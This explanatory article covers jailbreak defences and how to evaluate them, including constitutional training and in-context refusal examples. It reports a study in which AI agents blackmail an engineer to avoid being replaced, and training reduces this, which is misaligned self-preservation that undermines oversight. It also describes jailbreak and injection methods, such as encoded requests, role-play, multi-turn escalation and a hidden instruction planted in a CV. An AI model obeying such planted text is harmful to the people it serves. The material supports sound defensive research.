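# How well constitutional training and many-shot prompting protect language models from jailbreaks

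## Jailbreaks, direct requests and the defences under test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers have been training models to resist them ever since, with mixed results. Two of the simplest defences are to train the model on a written list of principles and to put examples of refusal in its prompt. Researchers report that both make plain harmful requests fail more often. Attacks are harder to stop when the attacker spreads the request over several messages, presents it as role-play or encodes it. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a paper on a newer kind of defence, reports that a protective prompt did reasonably well against attacks that fit in one message, but not against attacks that built up over a conversation.

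### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first train every chat model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they use a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the model's weights until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it. The resulting base model will continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a forum argument or a page of a chemistry textbook, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse them.

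Turning a pretrained model into an assistant takes further training on a much smaller, better dataset. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal replies to sample requests. Next, people compare replies and choose the better ones, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, describes one shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on pairs of chosen and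 rejected replies, without a separate reward model.

Safety training uses the same methods with different examples. Developers add harmful requests to the data and reward replies that decline them, called refusals. They also penalise refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless.

Safety training does not reliably delete what the model learned in pretraining. The model refuses a request because training made a refusal the likely continuation of that particular prompt. A sufficiently different prompt may make another continuation more likely.

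### Why rules, examples and messages share one channel

A deployed chat model receives more than the user's question. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, followed by any worked examples, the conversation so far, any documents the application has fetched, and finally the new message. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe all of this as a single continuous stream of tokens.

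Developers divide the stream with role tags, special markers that label each stretch of text as the system's, the user's or the model's own. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents quite different tags across model families, each fixed by the format the developer used in training. The tags also indicate how much authority the text has. System instructions should take priority over the user's, and the model should treat a fetched web page as information rather than as instructions.

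But the model learns this ranking, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. A database engine can keep commands separate from data, so a programmer can permanently prevent SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues examined the internals of several models and found that the role a model assigned to a passage often depended more on the passage's style than on its tag.

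This is why a defence can consist only of text. A developer's rules or examples can shift what the model writes next, but so can a user's. Both are part of the same input and can pull the model in different directions. The developer's text has an advantage only to the extent that training has taught the model to favour text with the developer's tags.

### Requests, jailbreaks and injections

A direct request is a harmful request that the user states plainly in one message. It is the baseline for judging jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as submitting a modified version of a request that the model would refuse, in the hope of getting an answer to the original. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 unmodified requests in the paper's main test set, and Claude v1.3 answered none. Both models date from spring 2023, and refusing direct requests was already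 close to a solved problem on that small set, so a defence's score on direct requests is weak evidence of how well it handles anything else.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that is meant to get around restrictions on the model's output, so the term includes failed attempts. For measurement, it helps to use the word only for attempts that succeed. The attack success rate is then the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as having produced harmful help.

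Injection overlaps with jailbreaking but is a different idea. In a direct injection, the user types an instruction that tries to override the model's rules. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction in something that the model will process later. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim. Direct injection requires only the ability to send the model messages, while indirect injection requires control over a document or web page that the model will read.

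Only some jailbreaks are injections. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as an injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role, such as by imitating a system prompt. A harmful request in cipher is a jailbreak but not an injection, because it doesn't override an instruction or impersonate anyone. Conversely, a user who persuades a shop's customer-service bot to write sonnets has carried out an injection without getting harmful help.

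The literature does not follow these distinctions. NIST first defines direct prompt injection narrowly, as user instructions that conflict with higher-trust ones such as the system prompt. A few pages later, it uses the same term for users' attempts to reach harmful capabilities in general, and includes safety training among the remedies. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any malicious instruction that the attacker supplies through user-visible input, which is broad enough to include a plain harmful request. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls an attack "direct" whenever the user is the attacker, however elaborately the attack is disguised.

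A claim that a defence nearly eliminates "direct" attacks could refer to plain requests, attempts to override the system prompt, or everything a hostile user might type. Plain requests are by far the easiest to stop. A figure is almost useless for choosing a defence unless the researchers state which of these they measured.

### The defences

In constitutional training, the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and a model uses it to criticise replies or to judge which of two replies is better. These critiques and judgements replace some of the human labels used in ordinary preference training. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that this can save annotation effort, though people still choose the principles. The training changes the model's weights, so the defence remains wherever the model is used, and the principles need not be repeated in each prompt.

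Refusal examples leave the weights alone. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced the method under the name in-context defence. The developer collects *k* harmful requests *x₁ … xₖ*, pairs each with a refusal *y₁ … yₖ*, and puts the pairs ahead of whatever the user sends. For a user message *x*, the model therefore receives

[*x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x*]

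and tends to continue the pattern. Each pair is a "shot". To get the refusals, the developer can simply send the harmful requests to the safety-trained model, without any attack, and keep what comes back. That is cheap, but it has a consequence that is easy to miss: examples made this way show the model refusing direct requests, which it mostly did already. Whether the pattern stretches to disguised ones is an empirical matter.

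A third option is to leave the chat model as it is and add a separate classifier to block harmful inputs, outputs, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests such filters on a model that already had safety training. Despite the shared word "constitution", this differs from the first defence because the written principles are used to generate training examples for the filter, not to change the chat model's weights. NIST warns that attackers can also target separate filters, and that these filters may fail on the same inputs as the chat model.

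The term "many-shot" is best known as the name of an attack. In Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, the attacker fills the prompt with many invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with requests, and the model then complies with the real request too. In-context defence relies on the same mechanism, but its examples show refusals and come from the developer instead of the user. The 2023 paper that proposed this defence also proposed a small-scale version of the attack. Because "many-shot prompting" can mean either, it is safer to call the attack "many-shot jailbreaking" and the defence "in-context defence".

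### Two causes of failure

A model that refuses a request in plain words may still answer the same request in another form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues propose two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Most later work starts from this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. These objectives agree on most prompts, so an attacker looks for one where they conflict. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A user asks for the ending and adds that the reply must open with a line of delighted agreement. The model writes the line because the added instruction is harmless and it has been trained to follow harmless instructions. In its pretraining text, a refusal hardly ever comes right after delighted agreement, so pretraining makes the model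 more likely to continue by revealing the ending.

To check whether the agreeable opening made the attack work, Wei and colleagues compared it with a neutral greeting. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 22% of the 32 requests with the agreeable opening and 6% with the neutral greeting. In a second pair of tests, they told the model to avoid the usual phrases of refusal, and it gave harmful help on 25% of requests. When they inverted those rules, it gave none. Each request had one try per attack, with the randomness in the model's output turned off, and the researchers judged the replies by hand. The differences are in the expected direction, but the numbers are small, since 22% of 32 requests is seven and 6% is two. Claude v1.3 refused every request in both versions of the first test, so its results can't show whether the opening makes a difference for that model.

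Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, leaving a model with abilities that its safety training never touched. It can happen even when no objectives conflict. In the same detective novel example, suppose the model learned Welsh from the web, but every training example of guarding the ending was in English. If someone asks about the ending in Welsh, the model may simply answer, because it can read the question and nothing in the safety data resembled it.

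The best evidence for this cause in *Jailbroken* is a comparison between a weaker model and a stronger one. Wei and colleagues wrote the 32 requests in a common character encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them. It gave harmful help on 3%, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could decode the text and gave harmful help on 34%, so it seems to have learned to read the encoding without learning to refuse harmful requests written in it. The two models differ in other ways, but GPT-4 was harder to break with role-play, so a general weakness does not explain the result.

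If this is right, scale alone will not fix either problem. Larger models acquire more abilities for safety training to cover. As for competing objectives, Wei and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning objective behind InstructGPT penalises drifting away from the base model and rewards predicting pretraining text well, so the training objective itself includes a trade-off between safety and fluent continuation. They also argue that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects. This applies to classifiers because a filter that cannot decode an input cannot flag it.

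This explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the commercial models they tested, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers do not understand well enough, and set out to refine it. The two causes can also act together, and the strongest single attacks in *Jailbroken* drew on both. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on GPT-4, and the same was true of Claude.

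Wei and colleagues agree with NIST on where two of the three attack families that trouble these defences belong in this scheme. Both put role-play under competing objectives, because the user gives detailed instructions for playing a character, and following them well conflicts with refusing. Both put encoded inputs under mismatched generalisation, along with ciphers, altered spellings and translation into less common languages.

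Neither Wei and colleagues nor NIST assign escalation over several turns to one of the two causes. Wei and colleagues left multi-round attacks as an open question, and NIST lists Crescendo, a method that starts with innocuous messages and works towards the harmful one, under automated attacks. There is some reason to suspect mismatched generalisation. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, gave models the same content in single-message and multi-message form and found that attack success differed, so a defence against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, add that researchers had mostly tested defences on automated, single-turn attacks. If safety training had the same focus, it would cover long conversations thinly, as it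 does Welsh.

Competing objectives could explain it just as well. After several helpful replies on a subject, another helpful reply is a more natural continuation than a sudden refusal. Adding multi-turn conversations to the safety data should help a lot if the problem is coverage, but may help less than the amount of data suggests if the problem is competing objectives.

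## How to measure whether a defence works

A test of a defence compares the same model with and without the defence. The developer chooses the harmful requests, the attacks, the number of tries the attacker gets, and the judge. Some of these choices can change the result as much as a good defence does. The developer then runs the attacks against both versions of the model, and also gives the defended version harmless requests to check whether it now refuses more of those too.

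### Choosing the harmful requests

Researchers usually take their test requests from a public set. An early and popular set, AdvBench, has 520 requests written by a language model, and many of them repeat each other. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) counts 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, so a defence that recognises that one question passes 24 times.

Later test sets are more carefully designed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images. Researchers can use 100 of them for development but are asked not to tune an attack or a defence on the other 410. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has only 100 harmful requests, but pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a fake charity's business plan is paired with a request to describe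 businesses that have misused donations. A defence that reacts only to the topic will refuse both.

The requests also have to be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked through 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of these requests with no attack. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such questions is being useful, so a high score on this set is weak evidence about safety.

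A test request can also fail because it is impossible to answer. Souly and colleagues mention one that asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which no model should have. For their own set of 313, they kept only requests that current models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. A quick way to check any set is to send the requests to the undefended model first, without any jailbreak. If it answers a third of them, researchers should review the requests before attributing the result to the model.

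### Choosing the attacks

A static test replays a fixed collection of known attacks. It is easy to run and anyone can repeat it, but people developed those attacks against other models, often older and without the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, or at least sees the model's replies and adjusts the attack. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve.

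That lower bound can be far below the true success rate. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included protective prompts, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Each automated attack proposed an input, scored the result, then revised and tried again. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. On a subset of cases where the researchers could compare the two methods, the human participants collectively broke every case and the automated search broke 69%.

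Most of these defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Of those built for jailbreaks, an automatically optimised protective prompt failed against 98% of attacks on HarmBench requests, and a model specially trained against harmful output failed against all of them. The 12 defences did not include constitutional training or in-context defence, so the results don't measure how well either works. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power and used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They do show that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on a static test and still give almost no protection against a determined attacker.

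Even if a defence survives a good adaptive test, someone else may break it later. Nasr and colleagues recommend that small teams spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since the people who built it are often best placed to find its weak points, and then make it easy for outsiders to try.

### Fixing the attempt budget

"Attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that succeed (the rate per attempt) or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds (the rate per request). The formula in HarmBench gives the rate per attempt. Many jailbreak papers report the rate per request, which cannot fall as the attacker makes more attempts.

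Suppressing most single attempts may not stop an attacker who can retry. If a hypothetical defence cuts success per attempt from 40% to 5%, and the attacker can try each request 20 times independently, the chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An attacker who needs only one answer therefore gets it about 64% of the time, compared with practically 100% without the defence.

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one attack gets more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The paper counted the best of 392 replies to each request for its own attack, but only one reply for the rival. With 392 tries, a request that has a 1% chance of success each time will succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 replies from a small Llama 2 chat model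 to each of the 160 plain requests described above, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful, compared with a reported 31% for a single try. The strongest of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may therefore have come from repeated tries, although the judges were not identical and some of the requests were harmless.

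Tries are rarely independent, though, so the success rate for one try isn't enough to calculate the rate for 20. If a tenth of requests work half the time and the rest never work, the average is still 5% per try, but 20 tries will break only that tenth, so the success rate per request is 10% instead of 64%. Any such variation in difficulty between requests lowers the rate below what the simple formula gives. An adaptive attacker raises it by learning from each failure, which improves the odds of later tries. The only safe way to learn the success rate for 20 tries is to run 20 tries.

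Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how success grows when an attacker keeps sending small random variations of the same request. Across the models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, the rate per request roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries and the logarithm is natural. With one try, N^(−b) equals 1 and the success rate is e^(−a), so *a* describes how well the model resists at the start. The exponent *b* describes how fast extra tries wear that resistance down. If *b* were zero, repetition would gain the attacker nothing.

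With invented values of *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.3, the success rate is 5% after one try, 29% after 20, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000. The rate starts at the same value as in the example above but climbs more slowly than it would if the tries were independent. A defence that raises *a* without changing *b* multiplies the number of tries an attacker needs by a fixed factor. With *b* at 0.3, doubling *a* means about ten times as many tries for the same success rate. Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied a good deal.

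Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries also predicted the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, though the predictions were too low for models that ended with high success rates. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the law is only approximate, because the overall curve averages over prompts of unequal difficulty. This makes the exponent *b* drift as N grows, so that at large budgets extra tries help more than a fixed *b* predicts, which would fit the low forecasts. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and may not carry over to larger ones, but it is a reason not to extrapolate far from a short test.

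Short tests also mislead when attacks are adaptive. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that sent ten attacks per round and revised them after each round. One defence, which repeated its security rules before and after the user's text, leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds. The severity of its worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale of 0 to 1. Deep and colleagues conclude that testing for fewer than 50 to 100 rounds risks seriously overstating how well a defence works.

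The study's data suggest that even a 100-round test is lenient. It would have missed the first severe leaks in the two most durable defences that relied on the model to protect itself, which came in rounds 247 and 277. However, most of the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of testing, and the study measured whether a model revealed secrets from its system prompt, not whether it gave harmful help. The exact threshold probably won't transfer to jailbreaks, but defences against them might also hold for many rounds and then fail suddenly, and a short test cannot rule that out.

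### Choosing and checking the judge

The simplest judge searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. It therefore miscounts replies that neither refuse nor help. An earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic was enough to jailbreak GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the test and read the full replies, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent.

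Their alternative, the StrongREJECT rubric, asks a language model three questions about each reply: whether it refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings from 1 to 5 rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero however long it is. A reply with a middling 3 for specificity and a full 5 for being convincing scores 0.75.

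To check the rubric, five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies on the same scale. Compared with their ratings, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and the rubric overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of 17 attack methods correlated negatively with the human ranking, so a researcher relying on it could pick the wrong attack as the strongest.

Chao and colleagues ran a similar check on six judges, using 300 prompts and replies that three experts had labelled. The judges included Llama Guard, a safety filter built on Meta's Llama 2.

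| Judge | Agreement with experts | Safe replies flagged as harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase rules | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 70B with a custom prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The HarmBench classifier performed nearly as well as the StrongREJECT rubric in Souly and colleagues' comparison, but here it flagged over a quarter of the safe replies. A judge that is accurate on one set of replies may be less accurate on another.

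Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what these errors do to a result. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, then on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

The invented defence cuts success per attempt from 40% to 5%, a reduction of seven-eighths. With the error rates for GPT-4 in the table, the measured rate would fall from 42% to 14%, a reduction of two-thirds. With those for the original Llama Guard, it would fall from 21% to 11%, a reduction of about half. A third of the examples were harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, so false alarms on ordinary refusals may well be rarer than in the table.

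Repeated tries make false alarms a much bigger problem. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe replies and its errors are independent, 20 safe replies to the same request will produce at least one false alarm 88% of the time, making a perfect defence look poor. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged reply before counting it as a successful jailbreak. This is usually practical because the judge has already ruled out most replies. Researchers also need to read a sample of the unflagged replies, or they won't notice if the judge misses most of the harm, as the original Llama Guard did.

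The judge also has to make each kind of mistake equally often on both versions of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models each give harmful help half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The rates differ because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other. A defence that changes how the model phrases its replies could easily produce such a gap. Most judges are also language models, so an attack can fool the judge instead of the model under test. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

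### Comparing the two runs

The undefended and defended runs should use the same model version, requests, attempt budget, judge and limit on reply length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length limit alone could move the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges used in earlier work, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. The attack inputs can differ, because an adaptive attacker should be allowed to search again against the defended model with the same budget.

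Papers then report the improvement either in percentage points or as a relative reduction. If a defence cuts the success rate per attempt from 40% to 5%, that is a reduction of 35 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 87.5%. A fall from 4% to 0.5% is also a relative reduction of 87.5%, but it is only 3.5 points, and the model was already refusing nearly everything. A percentage reduction therefore means little without the starting figure. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, for instance, did not all start from the same baseline. The reduction also depends on whether success is measured per attempt or per request. If an attacker has 20 independent tries at each request, the defence in the first example cuts the success rate per request from about 100% to 64%, a relative reduction of only 36%.

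A perfect score needs a confidence interval too. If an attack fails on all 100 requests, its true success rate could still be above zero, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, runs from 0 to 3.7%. When no attack succeeds, the upper end is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), where n is the number of requests. For the 32 requests in *Jailbroken*, that gives 10.7%. Getting it below 1% takes about 380 requests. Repeated tries at one request tend to succeed or fail together, so trying the same 100 requests 20 times each does not give 2,000 independent cases.

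Small differences deserve the same caution. Five successes in 100 give an interval from 2.2% to 11.2%, which overlaps with the interval for zero successes, so 100 requests are barely enough to tell those results apart. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These intervals also account only for chance in which requests were selected, so a weak attack or a biased judge can put the true rate well outside them.

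### Testing harmless requests

Over-refusal tests use harmless questions that look harmful. *XSTest* (2023) attributes over-refusal to models being too sensitive to certain words, so that a model may treat a question about how to blow up a balloon like one about a bomb. The test has 250 hand-written safe prompts. By 2024 these had become too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues report in *OR-Bench* (2024) that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of them properly.

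OR-Bench is a larger replacement, with 80,000 prompts. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and the benchmark kept those that a panel of three other models judged safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Another 600 prompts are harmful, to catch any model that does well by answering everything. Across 32 models, most of those that looked safer because they refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89.

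Defences can also make models refuse safe questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open models. The most effective had the model check the request for harm before answering. It cut Mistral 7B's acceptance of unsafe questions from 28% to 1%, but it made Gemma 2 9B refuse outright more than half the safe questions in XSTest. This defence would have looked like the best choice if only harmful requests had been tested.

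A defence can also make answers worse without refusing. Jia, Shao and colleagues object in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) to the common practice of asking a judge whether the defended model's answers are better than a reference model's. A damaged model can still win if the reference model is weak. They recommend tasks with known correct answers, which show any loss of accuracy directly. Zhang and colleagues also count the extra tokens a defence uses, since some defences process each request several times and the developer pays for every pass.

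### A grid for reading any result

The table below combines these elements for the attack families that matter most here. Each result cell should give the rate per attempt, the rate per request, the budget and the judge.

| Input | What counts as one attempt | Without the defence | With the defence | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | One message | …% / …% | …% / …% | The attacker repeats it up to the full budget |
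| Multi-turn escalation | One whole conversation, with a fixed maximum number of turns | …% / …% | …% / …% | The paper also gives the total number of messages |
| Role-play | One message, or one conversation if the scene runs over several | …% / …% | …% / …% | The reply gives real help, not just a villain's tone |
| Encoded input | One message | …% / …% | …% / …% | The judge can read the reply, and garbled replies count separately from refusals |
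| Harmless request | One message | …% refused | …% refused | Partial refusals count |

Setting equal budgets for the multi-turn row takes some care. In twenty conversations of ten messages each, the attacker sends 200 messages, so a comparison with 20 direct requests makes the multi-turn attack look more effective than it is. The fairest papers compare the two attacks twice, once with equal numbers of attempts and once with equal numbers of messages.

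Each row shows how much the defence helps against one kind of attack. The undefended column also shows whether a disguise adds anything. If role-play with 20 tries does no better than the plain request with 20 tries, the role-play was not the reason it worked. Most papers will leave several cells empty. The highest figure in the defended column matters more than the average, because attackers can choose the attack that works best.

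## Training a model on written principles

Constitutional training was first developed to reduce the need for human labels. Ordinary preference training typically needs tens of thousands of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced the human labels for harm with a model's own judgements, guided by 16 short principles. The human labels had also rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic's earlier model often gave stock refusals, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving them for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted the new model to decline and explain why. They left resistance to attack for future work and reported no attack success rates.

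### Criticise, revise, fine-tune

The first stage turns harmful replies into acceptable ones and trains on the results. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, so its first replies were usually harmful. For each harmful request, they followed the same steps:

1. Sample a reply from the assistant.
2. Draw a principle at random and ask the same assistant to criticise its reply in the light of that principle.
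3. Ask it to rewrite the reply so that the criticism no longer applies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles, four rounds in all.
5. Pair the original request with each rewritten reply and fine-tune a pretrained model on the pairs.

The pairs leave out the criticism and the principle, so the new model learns to give the improved reply straight away.

Suppose, for the detective novel from earlier, that a publisher's constitution says the assistant should not spoil the ending of a book. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant names the gardener. When asked to criticize this reply, the assistant points out that the reader may not have finished the book. It then rewrites the reply, declining to name the murderer and offering to discuss the clues up to the chapter the reader has reached. The training pair consists of the reader's question and the rewritten reply.

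Bai and colleagues did this with 182,831 prompts. People trying to provoke harmful replies wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest by imitating such examples. Four revisions per prompt gives about 731,000 training pairs. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained the model on two ordinary replies to each of 135,296 harmless prompts. Many of the harmful prompts were partial conversations, so the method was not limited to single messages. But the human-written prompts predate ChatGPT's release and the jailbreaks that users later shared for it.

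The first revision usually removed most of the harm from a reply, and later ones made small improvements. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first replies. When Bai and colleagues skipped the criticism and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores, though many of the 16 were near-duplicates, so this doesn't show that the content of a constitution is unimportant. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored each round of revisions as more harmless but less helpful than the last.

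### Learning from comparisons

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both replies and a principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply is better. In the novel example, reply A is a refusal with an offer to discuss the clues, while reply B is a refusal that mentions that the gardener had a motive. The feedback model might give A a probability of 80%.

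A preference model then learns to give each reply a score, *r*, that reflects these judgements. If the feedback model gives reply A a probability *p*, the standard loss for that pair is

−*p* log σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) − (1 − *p*) log σ(*r*_B − *r*_A)

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is smallest when the difference equals log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 1.39 for a probability of 80%.

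Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing between two replies. This made its judgements more accurate but pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A probability of 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6 between the replies, and models trained on such labels learned to give extreme replies. Training worked better when they limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the difference at 0.41.

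Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model, π, to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's reply and E is an average over both. The KL term measures how far the model's replies have drifted from those of a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The coefficient β sets the penalty for drifting. Without it, the model could settle on any text that the preference model happens to overrate. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained for too long, as the model began to lecture people or to add the same reassuring phrases to most of its replies.

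Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead. For a preferred reply *y*_w and a rejected reply *y*_l, the loss is

−E[log σ(β log(π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)))]

Each fraction compares how likely a reply is under the model in training with how likely it is under the reference model, which standard DPO keeps frozen. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. For a fixed β, the loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it can also fall when both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls by a larger factor.

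Both objectives average over prompts in the training data, so any protection against requests the data doesn't cover, like the Welsh question about the ending, has to come from generalisation.

Bai and colleagues had paid workers hold open-ended conversations with two models at a time and choose the better reply at each step. They collected 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness across 24 versions of the models, and converted them to Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which only the differences between ratings have meaning. After the first stage of training, the constitutional model was more harmful than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but after both stages it was significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels.

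These ratings can't be converted to attack success rates, because a model can win a comparison by being less harmful than the other model while still giving harmful help. The researchers also told the workers to prefer an explained refusal to an equally harmless evasive one, which favoured the new method. The workers' conversations resembled the training data, so the test shows little about attacks that look different.

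### Adding documents about good conduct

More recent versions of constitutional training try to improve generalisation by teaching the principles before or alongside the replies. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to the legal research group LawAI, the company treats it as the final authority on how Claude should be and behave. Such a document can guide the writing of training data, inform the model's reasoning or serve as a standard for scoring its behaviour.

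In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic uses such documents. Their hypothesis, which is close to mismatched generalisation, is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI, and much of that comes from science fiction. To counter this, they train the base model, before chat training, on a large number of model-written documents that discuss the constitution or tell stories about AIs behaving well. The documents can describe a character's reasons at length, which is hard to do in a short reply to a user.

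The tests used "honeypots", fictional scenarios that give an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Training on both stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Another experiment compared ways of showing the model good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation only reduced this to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers generated the examples with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training. A much smaller dataset with no honeypots, in which an assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well.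 The most important step in making this dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

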